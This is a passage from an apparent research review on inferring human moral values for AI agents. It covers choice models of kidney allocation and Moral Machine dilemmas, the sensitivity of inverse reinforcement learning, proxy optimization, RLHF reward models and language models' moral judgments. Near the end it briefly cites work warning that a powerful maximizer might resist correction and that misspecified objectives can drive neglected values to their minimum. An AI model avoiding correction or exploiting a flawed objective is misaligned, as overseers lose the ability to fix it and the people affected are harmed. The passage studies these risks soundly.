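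Agrawal and colleagues added a principle to that effect, and another favouring the young over the old after finding a similar cluster of errors in dilemmas about age. They also added principles for the four other contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had varied: fitness, sex, social status and the number of lives. These six principles closed a third of the gap in accuracy between the hybrid model and the network. In three more rounds, the researchers closed the rest by, for example, adding principles about pregnant women and doctors and letting the principles interact with the crossing signal and the direction of the car.

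An automatic search for missing features did less well. Agrawal and colleagues gave a model all the hybrid model's features and their two-way and three-way interactions, then repeatedly removed the ones that made no clear difference. The model's accuracy never rose above 75.9 per cent. Capturing the useful principles, such as "all people on one side, all animals on the other", would have required interactions among about twenty features, because they describe whole groups.

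They then recruited 2,086 new participants to check three of the patterns they had found:

- **Criminals.** In a choice between a person and a dog, 63 to 78 per cent saved the person if he was a criminal, depending on the circumstances. For a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult, the figure was 79 to 91 per cent.
- **Children with adults.** In the original data, when a boy was crossing illegally in the car's path, 64 per cent saved him rather than an old man. When another adult was present on each side, only 52 per cent saved the boy's side. The new experiment found a difference in three of the four cases where Agrawal and colleagues expected one, although the paper's tables for the two datasets show it going in opposite directions, perhaps because of swapped column headings.
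- **Missing signals.** If there was no crossing signal, participants treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if he were crossing illegally. They gave a woman or an athlete more benefit of the doubt.

The hybrid model can't represent the second pattern, because the extra adult adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that people excuse a child for jaywalking but blame the adult who is with him.

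The final model, which caught up with the network in accuracy, has about 200 weights instead of 22, which is a lot for a user to check. Many of its principles also refer to both groups at once. For example, three pedestrians get a bonus for being the larger group if there are two on the other side, but not if there are four. A group's score therefore depends on the alternative, as with Sen's dinner guest and the last apple, so the model is no longer a utility function in the strict sense.

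### Editing features before adding them

Cousins and colleagues compared models of individual people, using the kidney decisions that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. They propose that people decide in two steps. A person first edits each feature by some rule, for example by treating any number of dependents above zero as the same, and then compares the patients' totals. They derive this model from conditions on the probability that a person chooses one option over another:

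- **Complementarity:** the order in which the options appear makes no difference.
- **Weak transitivity:** the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C.
- **Codomain span:** for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that the person would reject in its favour with exactly that probability.
- **Noninteractive compositionality:** the effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both.
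- **Conditionally interactive compositionality:** this is a weaker version of the previous condition. It exempts a few "context" features, which may alter how the person edits the others.

Anyone who meets the first three conditions chooses as though every option had a single score:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(h(A) - h(B))$$

Here *h* is the score and σ is an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic curve. If the fourth condition also holds, the score is a sum of separately edited features, $h(x) = \sum_i h_i(x_i)$. Under the fifth condition, the editing can depend on the context. Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as weaker than those of classical choice theory and compatible with many heuristics. Weak transitivity alone doesn't require a utility function, but the first three conditions together produce one, with noise.

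The logistic linear model is a special case in which every editing rule is linear. Cousins and colleagues trained each model on 70 per cent of a person's answers and tested it on the rest. They also simulated five users who followed heuristics from the kidney interviews.

| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated users (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic linear model | .90 | .89 | .85 |
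| Two-step editing model | .90 | .90 | .89 |
| Neural network | .89 | .86 | .87 |
| Decision tree | .83 | .79 | .82 |

The editing model predicted real people's choices at most one percentage point better than linear models did. Keswani and colleagues had concluded from their interviews that linear models are "difficult to justify for moral decisions". That may be true of them as descriptions of how people decide, but they predicted choices almost as well as any alternative. The study's design may be part of the reason. In Study One, each feature had only three levels, such as zero, one or two dependents, so a straight line could misplace only the middle level. With ten levels, it could misplace more of them. Decision trees predicted worst, although they look more like the if-then rules that some interviewees described.

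The editing model found patterns that the linear model missed. For a participant called P4, both models identified dependents and alcoholic drinks as the most important features and past crimes as mostly irrelevant. Only the editing model showed that the first dependent mattered much more to P4 than the second, and that years of life gained counted only if the patient had no dependents. Its accuracy for P4 was .78, compared with .76 for the linear model and .70 for the decision tree. The .02 difference between the editing and linear models is smaller than the variation between repeated tests, so the argument for preferring the editing model is that it describes P4 more believably. Nobody has asked P4 whether that description is correct.

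The simulated users allow a stricter check, because their rules are known. The editing model beat the linear model for four of them. The exception was a user who simply counts how many features favour each patient. This rule can produce circular preferences:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents | Years on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Sam | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Tariq | 5 | 2 | 4 |

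Rosa beats Sam on years gained and dependents, Sam beats Tariq on years gained and waiting time, and Tariq beats Rosa on dependents and waiting time. No single score per patient can reproduce this cycle, however the model edits the features. The editing model's advantage is therefore over fixed linear weights, and its success doesn't count against utility functions in general. If anything, it suggests that a more flexible utility function can imitate most of the heuristics people report.

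### Values and norms in the ultimatum game

All the models so far assume that people choose by the features of the options. People may instead do what they think others expect. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compared these explanations using the *ultimatum game*, in which one player demands a share of a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers had data on 5,950 human demands and replies, and they simulated four populations of 32 players:

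- **Learners** care only about money and repeat the actions that have paid well.
- **Value-based agents** weigh wealth against fairness and choose the option with the highest utility.
- **Norm-based agents** infer what others expect. A proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted. A responder rejects anything above the average demand it has seen.
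- **Mixed populations** contain some value-based and some norm-based agents.

The value-based agents couldn't use a linear utility function. Mercuur and colleagues measure wealth as the share of the money a player gets, and fairness as 1 for an equal split, falling to 0 when one player takes everything. Above an equal split, each extra unit of money therefore costs twice as much fairness as it adds in wealth. An agent with linear utility would demand exactly half if wealth had less than twice the weight of fairness, and everything if it had more. People's demands vary much more than that. Mercuur and colleagues used this function instead:

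$$u = -\frac{i_w}{s_w + c} - \frac{i_f}{s_f + c}$$

$s_w$ and $s_f$ are the satisfaction of wealth and fairness, $i_w$ and $i_f$ are their importance, and *c* is a constant. The function heavily penalizes a low score on either value, so it favours compromises. With *c* at 0.5, an agent that gives wealth and fairness equal importance demands about 525 out of 1,000.

The table compares the agents with people playing the game for the first time. The norm-based and learning agents had played practice rounds until their behaviour settled.

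| Players | Average demand (out of 1,000) | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 81% |
| Value-based agents | 561 | 82% |
| Learners | 551 | 60% |
| Norm-based agents | 494 | 50% |

The value-based agents match people almost exactly, but a close fit isn't surprising with two settings to adjust and two averages to match. Mercuur and colleagues searched about 80,000 combinations of these settings, the average difference in importance between wealth and fairness and how much that difference varies between agents, for the one that came closest to the human results. The learners still failed to match people after similar tuning of their one setting, so the comparison is still evidence against the learning model.

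A model can match the averages and still not match individuals. At the best settings, nearly two thirds of the simulated proposers would demand exactly half the money and about one in fifty would demand all of it, whereas Mercuur and colleagues describe human demands as following a bell curve.

Over ten rounds, people's demands rose slightly, while their acceptance rate fell and then recovered. Value-based agents never change their behaviour, so they can't reproduce these shifts. Norm-based proposers followed the human demands closely, but norm-based responders rejected about half of all demands after the first round, far more than people did. Populations that mixed the two kinds of agent came closest overall. With about 10 norm-based agents out of 32, most simulated averages were within the range expected from the human data, although no mixture matched every round. A value-aware agent that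 explained people's behaviour only by their values would have missed whatever makes them adjust to one another.

### Harm to one person or to several

A more recent experiment used real discomfort. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to decide who should undergo a cold-pressor test, a painful exposure to ice-cold water. Participants could assign a long exposure to one person, or assign three or four people shorter exposures that added up to at least as much pain. They chose the group 59 per cent of the time and, on average, imposed 68 more seconds of pain overall to avoid singling one person out.

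A utilitarian would minimize total harm, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls would minimize the harm to whoever is worst off. The model that fitted best weighs these two aims against each other and adds a personal threshold for how much harm to one person is acceptable. Averaged over the roughly 10,200 choices, it gave people's decisions a probability about 1.2 times as high as a model based only on harm to the worst-off person, and 1.4 times as high as one based only on total harm.

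This result favours weighted utility over either principle alone, but it doesn't show that each participant weighed the two. Each rival model assumed that all participants followed the same principle. If some were strict Rawlsians and others strict utilitarians, a model with an adjustable weight for each person would outperform both rivals even though nobody weighed the two principles. Zoh and colleagues also report a correlation of .99 between predicted and observed rates of sparing the single person, but a model can predict those rates accurately and still get many individual choices wrong.

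### Why equal accuracy leaves the process open

Models with nearly equal accuracy can imply very different things about what people value. In the final Moral Machine model, a man has a utility of 0.34 and a dog 0.33, and a separate principle that people come before animals is worth another 1.03. In the model found by the automatic search, which differs in accuracy by only one percentage point, a man has a utility of 0.69 and a dog 0.15. If an agent explained its decisions using the first model's utilities for a man and a dog, users would conclude that it values a man hardly more than a dog.

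Even if the designer knows the exact form of a person's decision rule, the weights may remain ambiguous. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, simulated ultimatum-game players whose demand is a weighted average of what their values recommend and what the norm recommends. Suppose the norm is 500 and three players all demand 600:

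| Player | Values recommend | Weight on values | Demand if the norm is 500 | Demand if the norm is 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 600 | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| Jonas | 700 | 0.5 | 600 | 650 |
| Kemal | 900 | 0.25 | 600 | 675 |

Two players can make the same demands even if one is far greedier, because the greedier player may also care more about what others expect. Only a change in the norm reveals the difference. When Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues gave an agent up to four rounds of play, an average of 69 combinations of settings fitted a player's demands equally well. After ten rounds, the agent could identify a single combination for only 57 per cent of players. Asking a couple of hypothetical questions, such as what the player would demand next if an earlier opponent had rejected the offer, raised this to 84 per cent. The players were simulated and followed the agent's own model of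 them, so real people would presumably be harder to identify.

Sometimes one formula fits two different procedures. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people used four experts' yes-or-no ratings to judge which of two products was better. A person using the *take-the-best* heuristic follows the most reliable expert who prefers one product and ignores the others. Binz and colleagues programmed this heuristic as a weighted sum of the ratings, with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. As with the lexical ordering of the commutes, the weights fall steeply enough that the sum always favours the same product as the heuristic. People's choices alone therefore can't show whether they added up all four ratings or stopped at the first expert who preferred one product.

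People's mistakes might still show whether they weigh all four experts' preferences or stop after consulting the best expert. If the best expert prefers A and the other three prefer B, the weighted sum favours A by only 0.125. If all four prefer A, it favours A by 1.875. A noisy weighted-sum model predicts many more mistakes in the first case, whereas someone who stopped at the best expert would make mistakes equally often in both cases.

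Binz and colleagues automated the method of Agrawal and colleagues. They used Centaur, an AI model trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, as the benchmark, and had a language model rewrite the simple models' code to correct their errors. After five rounds, the best models predicted choices about as well as Centaur. Several gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which put them between take-the-best and an ordinary weighted sum. People might decide in this intermediate way, or they might switch between the two methods.

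Response times add some information, but they don't fully show how people decide either. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* reports that the same kind of drift-diffusion model fits the speed and accuracy of both moral and simple perceptual choices, although the brain activity differs. Researchers can also ask people directly, using the questionnaire in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, how far they relied on rules, costs and benefits, intuition, and deliberation. When the same model fits two people equally well, their answers could at least show whether they think they decided in the same way.

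### Errors in hard cases

The principles that Agrawal and colleagues added raised the hybrid model's accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, or about 180,000 of the 15.2 million decisions, but the hybrid model's biggest errors were concentrated in particular kinds of dilemma. In the dilemma where 75 per cent of participants spared the jaywalker and killed the animal, it would have predicted the opposite choice and got three quarters of the decisions wrong. A driverless car that relied on the model would have run over jaywalkers to save dogs, even though the model's average accuracy was only slightly below the best available.

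The kidney results may hide errors of this kind. Cousins and colleagues tested their models on randomly generated pairs of patients. They left out the six repeated questions, which included the most divisive ones, because those weren't a random sample. In many random pairs, one patient is better in most respects, and almost any sensible model will choose that patient. If 80 per cent of pairs are easy, a model that gets 97 per cent of the easy pairs and 62 per cent of the hard ones right will be 90 per cent accurate overall. A model that did ten points better on only the hard pairs would score 92 per cent, a difference that a study of 15 people could easily miss.

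Researchers could report accuracy separately for questions that a person answers consistently, questions on which the person keeps changing their mind, and cases where rival models disagree, since only those disagreements can show which model is better. For P4, researchers could test pairs of patients who each have one dependent and differ only in the years of life they would gain. A linear model with any weight on years predicts that P4 will choose the patient who would gain more, while the editing model predicts that P4 will have no preference.

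## What happens when an agent learns from the wrong model of a person

Researchers usually test a model on the same kinds of cases they used to train it. Once an agent is in use, it also encounters cases its designer didn't expect, and it may search through many options for the one with the highest score. Either can turn a small error in describing a person into a large error in acting for them.

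### One wrong weight

Suppose a member of a kidney committee gives a patient 1 point for having any dependents, plus 0.1 for each year of life gained. A linear learner trains on her scores for many patients, with equal numbers who have 0, 1 and 2 dependents. Her points for dependents are 0, 1 and 1, so the best-fitting straight line gives 0.5 points per dependent. The learner still finds the correct weight of 0.1 for each year.

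This error is hard to notice in patients like those in the training data. If the years gained are spread evenly between 0 and 20, the learner picks a different patient from her in only about 8 per cent of random pairs. But then the hospital considers a patient with four dependents:

| Patient | Dependents | Years gained | Her score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
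| Y | 1 | 15 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

She would choose Y, but the learner chooses X. Across all pairs in which one patient has four dependents and the other has one, the learner disagrees with her about 47 per cent of the time, which is barely better than chance.

Searching a longer waiting list makes this worse, because the list is more likely to include someone whose score is badly wrong. A patient with eight dependents and one year to gain gets 4.1 points from the learner but 1.1 from her. No patient with two dependents or fewer can get more than 3 points from the learner, so it ranks this patient above all of them.

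### Why behaviour alone can't reveal values

In this example, the learner saw the committee member's actual scores. Usually an agent sees only what people do and has to assume something about how they turn their values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this link a *planner*, which includes all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they prove that any set of values fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

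Someone who always gives a donor kidney to the patient with more years of life to gain might want to save as many years as possible and choose well. They might also have no goal and act by rote, or want to save as few years as possible and choose wrongly every time. More observations can't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help to identify their values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the values and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. Saying that the person acts by rote adds almost nothing to that, while a realistic account of human values and biases adds a lot. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a few extra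 characters, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, and nobody has precisely defined what makes one reasonable.

No designer would build an agent that takes the perverse explanation seriously, but ruling it out requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, for example that people mostly try to get what they want. Less extreme cases are harder. If a committee member keeps choosing patients of normal weight over obese ones, the agent has to decide whether this reflects a value she would defend or a prejudice she would want corrected.

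More recent work accepts the problem and tries to narrow it with background knowledge. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, a shopper picks up a can of anchovies. They may want anchovies, or want tuna and have misread the label. An agent that already knows the shopper hates anchovies can infer that they misread the label. But the agent must have learned about that dislike through an earlier inference, which needed assumptions too.

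### How much a slightly wrong assumption matters

No designer will get the planner exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result.

The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation, but whose values the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by adding a strong bias towards the exact actions the learner observed, which they think real people are unlikely to have.

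The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some value gets more weight, it can't become more attractive again as the weight keeps rising. Then

$$E\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{(average error in the model of the person)}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the person's true weights and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Halving the error in the model halves the upper bound on the squared error in the weights. The constant *c* is large when choices depend sharply on the weights. The bound is loose when *c* is close to zero, as *c* would be in the Shanghai road network, where quite different weights led to the same routes.

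Hong and colleagues also tested this in simulations and with real people. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play made errors in inferring where they were trying to land, but these errors shrank steadily as its model came closer to how people really played. This is reassuring, but the learner had to infer only the pad's position, a single number. The intermediate models were also blends of perfect and real play, so the test didn't cover models that were wrong in other ways.

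Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in a learner's model of a person leave its conclusions about the best course of action unchanged. If the learner assumes that people always act optimally, any error can change those conclusions. If it uses the noisy model, in which better actions are only more likely, it still identifies the best course of action as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future or how their actions affect the world.

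An agent that assumes the wrong discount rate can misjudge what a person values. Suppose two patients care equally about comfort and health, and each is offered an operation that would reduce her comfort by 2 units now and improve her health by 10 units in ten years. The first patient discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, so she values the health gain at about 3.5 units today and accepts. The second discounts it by 20 per cent a year, values the gain at about 1.1 units and declines. If the agent assumes that the second patient also discounts by 10 per cent, it will conclude from her refusal that she cares at most 57 per cent as much about health as about comfort.

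*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations of a similar mistake. A short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes they can see both concludes that they don't much want the better one. Always assuming that people are noisily rational harmed the inference far more than their irrationality did. Short-sighted people's choices can reveal a lot about their values if the learner knows they are short-sighted.

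Skalse and Abate's 2022 results count any change in the ranking of plans as a failure, however small. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measured how large the errors can be. They found that even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate can lead the learner to values almost unrelated to the true ones. Two sets of values predict the same behaviour if they differ only in a bonus that one adds for entering a situation and takes back on leaving, but the bonus and its removal cancel out at only one discount rate. Any other rate leaves a remainder, which can outweigh everything the person cares about if the bonus is huge.

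They also criticize how Hong and colleagues measure error. If all the numbers are small, two sets of values can be numerically close and yet rank every plan in opposite orders. They add that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds.

Skalse and Abate show what a designer can't rule out when the person might have any values at all, while Hong and colleagues show what happens under milder conditions. A linear model with three weights usually can't represent huge bonuses that cancel out, so it may avoid the worst errors. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible values in this way, but warn that the true values must still be among them. No linear model can represent the committee member's threshold, so this restriction would exclude her true values.

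### Optimizing an incomplete list of values

Even a learner that observes people perfectly may leave out something they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to maximize only the first two. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100.

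If no score can fall below zero, the best result is 5 on each, for a total of 20. Instead, the system raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and lets the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, when an optimizer settles on a final state, every value missing from its objective is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimizer could reduce that value further to increase one that its objective includes.

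Whether this leaves people worse off depends on the website's starting scores. The total falls from 16 to 14.1 if the website began with 4 on each score, but rises from 12 to 14.1 if it began with 3 on each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which the loss can be as large as you like if the neglected values can fall low enough.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the neglected values may be unable to fall that far, so people can still end up better off. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though optimizing the wrong objective can also do harm in those cases. Neth's alternative starts from the idea that the best possible states usually include some of what the objective leaves out. If so, an optimizer that drives everything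 left out to its minimum can't reach any of those states.

Neth also points out that an objective can include every value and still combine them too simply, as the kidney learner's does. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study a version of this problem in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their agent's objective increases with everything people value, but it may trade one value against another at the wrong rate. Such an agent will at least reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, but for each of these outcomes, including the one people like least, some such agent heads towards it. A restaurant agent whose objective includes both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served might give up satisfaction completely.

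How much this costs depends on which outcomes are possible. Suppose a person's utility is 2*a* + *b*, but the agent maximizes *a* + 2*b*:

| Limit on *a* and *b* | Agent's choice | Person's utility | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* = 10 | *a* = 0, *b* = 10 | 10 | 20 |
| *a*² + *b*² = 100 | *a* ≈ 4.5, *b* ≈ 8.9 | 17.9 | 22.4 |

With the straight limit, the wrong weights cost half of the possible utility, but with the curved limit they cost only a fifth.

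Cross and colleagues also show that an agent's average accuracy can reveal little about which option it will choose. In their example, an agent sets two railway switches and agrees with people on three of the four possible settings, but gives the highest score to the one that causes a crash. With ten switches, it could agree with them on 1,023 of the 1,024 settings and still choose a crash. These results show that such agents are possible, but Cross and colleagues don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. They expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

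An agent can also get someone's values wrong by confusing means with ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even slight confusion between the two leads to very poor results. This supports de Font-Reaulx's worry about an agent that thinks Miriam values vaccination for its own sake.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the danger grows with the agent's ability. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based only on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, unless its designers provide an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An agent that acts at random is safe because serious damage takes skill. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and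 still produces valuable results. They note that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless.

Most value-aware agents are far from this extreme. The worst an agent choosing between two patients can do is give the kidney to the wrong one, but an agent that designs the whole allocation policy has far more options, and so more chances to find one whose value its model greatly overestimates.

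### Letting the agent choose the questions

People will answer only so many moral questions, so designers want each answer to be as informative as possible. In *active learning*, an algorithm uses the answers so far to pick the next question. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this works when people don't fit the algorithm's model.

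Keswani and colleagues simulated people who answered 5 to 50 questions, each comparing two cases described by 3 to 15 features. A linear model then predicted their answers to 1,000 new questions. The study compared asking random questions with two active methods of choosing them. One method asked about the pairs that were closest under its current model. The other, a Bayesian method, asked the question whose answer was expected to be most informative.

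| Simulated person | Did choosing the questions help? |
|---|---|
| Fixed linear weights | Yes |
| Weights change after 10 questions, five features | Yes, the Bayesian method soon recovers |
| Weights change after 20 or 30 questions, ten features | No, and it sometimes does harm |
| Uses if-then rules | Slightly with many features, not with few |
| A few features affect each other's weight | Yes |
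| Uses many features the model lacks | Hardly |
| Fixed weights, but noise in each answer | Yes, with the Bayesian method |
| Weights vary from question to question | Almost never |

The committee member's case shows why a wrong model can cancel the gain. The learner rates a patient with two dependents and 5 years the same as a patient with one dependent and 10 years, so it asks her to choose between them. She chooses the second patient, which suggests that dependents deserve less weight. The learner also gives equal ratings to a patient with one dependent and 5 years and a patient with no dependents and 10 years, so it asks about that pair too. She chooses the first patient, which suggests that dependents deserve more weight. The learner can keep asking well-chosen questions of both kinds without finding a weight that fits her answers.

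Active learning has a different problem when someone's values change, because the learner keeps choosing questions based partly on outdated answers. Choosing questions at random avoids this because it doesn't depend on earlier answers.

The last two rows of the table matter most for the kidney surveys, which don't show whether people apply fixed weights with some noise or use different weights on different days. Active learning would probably reduce the number of questions needed in the first case but not in the second. Keswani and colleagues didn't test active learning on real people, who may change their minds more gradually than the simulated people did.

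### Possible remedies

To fix a wrong model, Keswani and colleagues suggest a more flexible one, which could allow features to interact or combine linear models with if-then rules. If the kidney learner could give a separate score to each number of dependents, it would recover the committee member's 0, 1 and 1 exactly. It would still have no basis for scoring a patient with four dependents. The committee member might give that patient 1 point, or she might think a large family deserves more. Flexible models also need more answers, and choosing good questions for them is harder.

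An agent could instead keep several models that fit the data and consider them all. For patients X and Y, the linear model favours X by 0.5 points and the threshold model favours Y by 1 point. If the agent maximizes the average score, it should choose Y unless it is more than two-thirds confident in the linear model. The two models' scores are comparable only because both assign 0.1 points to a year of life. This approach also fails if neither model is right.

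The agent could also use disagreement between the models to decide when to ask, acting by itself when they all pick the same patient and consulting the committee member when they differ or when a patient is unlike any in the training data. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell provide some theoretical support for regular consultation. In their model, people benefit if they keep revising the agent's objective as the situation changes, even if the agent pursues each version in the worst possible way. This works only if the agent accepts the revisions, and Cross and colleagues warn that a powerful maximizer might try to avoid correction. They suggest building *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of always taking the top one. A quantilizer would make the patient with eight dependents less certain to get the kidney, but some people would object to leaving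 part of the decision to chance.

Even after asking the person, an agent may not know what to do. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health, and leaves open whether an agent should help them smoke. People also often have no settled view about unfamiliar cases, so their first answers may be the least reliable. Keswani and colleagues suggest a learner could ignore the first few answers or give older ones less weight. If the committee member has never considered a patient with four dependents, the agent could ask her about several similar patients, and ask again a few days later, before using her answers to decide about anyone else.

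## Language models compared with human moral judgment

Many people now ask large language models for moral advice. Unlike most value-aware agents, a language model normally has no explicit list of values and weights. But its developers tend to use a utility function when training it to give answers people like.

### How a utility function enters the training

People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one in each pair. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a neural network that scores any answer, to maximize the probability of these choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

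Suppose a user with two children asks whether it is okay not to pay for their brother's graduate school, and people compare an answer that puts the children first with one based on the duty to help family. If 60 out of 100 people prefer the first answer, the reward model learns to score it about 0.41 higher. It learns the same gap whether 60 people strongly prefer the first answer and 40 strongly prefer the second, or all 100 are torn and lean slightly towards the first. If people can't declare a tie, anyone who sees no difference still has to choose one. The data also don't include people's reasons, so they don't show whether someone chose an answer because it put the children first or because it was written more clearly.

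The last step can turn this narrow majority into a near-certain answer. If the penalty has strength β and the training works perfectly, the odds of the two answers become

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability of an answer before this training and *r* is the answer's score. If the model originally gave both answers equally often, it will put the children first 60 per cent of the time with β at 1, as people did, and 98 per cent of the time with β at 0.1.

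The comparisons may not reliably reflect what people value. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, people rarely noticed when an answer they had rejected was presented to them as their choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two requests, each in two wordings with the same meaning. Average ratings differed by about 18 points out of 100 between the wordings, but only about 13 per cent of participants changed a rating by 15 points or more, so a couple of people probably account for most of the difference.

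### Language models on the kidney committee

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on dilemmas from the earlier studies of people. In the first 14, the patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they disagreed about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, while GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured patients with more, as people did. These three models diverged from people once the patients also differed in age and drinking.

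In a second task, 289 people and the models compared eight kinds of patient, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People and models agreed on the best two and the worst two. Among the other four, people tended to put age before drinking, while many models did the reverse. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible and might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

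These four models behaved as though they used a lexical ordering. A weighted sum can reproduce that behavior if its weights differ enough in size, but such weights wouldn't fit the judgments of the people in the study, for whom drinking and health together sometimes outweighed age.

The models also answered the questions that Boerstler and colleagues had repeatedly asked people. Their choices matched people's in the easy cases, where over 90 per cent of people typically agreed. In several of the divisive cases, most models chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity.

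The models' answers varied much less than people's. Across the first 14 dilemmas, 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of each model's. This comparison makes the models look more rigid than they are, because much of the human variation comes from differences between people, whereas each model is a single respondent that answered 60 times. Participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues mostly kept to their own usual answers, even in the divisive cases. A model's consistency matters more when thousands of users consult it, since they will all get the same answer to a question they would have disagreed on.

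Models also rarely declined to choose. When the models could flip a coin, Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more often than the others, but still much less often than people. For most models, replacing the coin with an option such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

The researchers then *fine-tuned* four smaller models, that is, trained them further on a small set of 3,960 decisions by 132 people. They tested the models on ten more decisions by each person. The table shows the percentage of decisions each model predicted correctly.

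| Model | Forced choice: before | Forced choice: after | Coin allowed: before | Coin allowed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 69 | 41 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 74 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58 | 77 | 45 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 72 | 41 | 56 |
| Small neural network | – | 77 | – | 67 |
| Decision tree | – | 78 | – | 64 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot, but even the best language model did only about as well as a decision tree trained only on these decisions. Whatever the language models had learned about morality from their general training seems to have added little.

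The fine-tuned models did start to flip the coin, but mostly at the wrong times. Over 60 per cent of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. In the first study by McElfresh and colleagues, people flipped 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, 70 per cent of the flips made by a model flipping at random would be wrong, so the fine-tuned models may not have been much better than chance. However, their prompts described only the patients, so the models had no information about the person they were predicting, such as whether that person flips whenever both patients have a strong claim.

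### Disagreement and the values people mention

Results for everyday conflicts are similar. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,618 dilemmas that people posted on a Reddit advice forum in late 2024, with 51,776 judgements from other users. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the posts to make it harder for models to rely on memorized discussions. Ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

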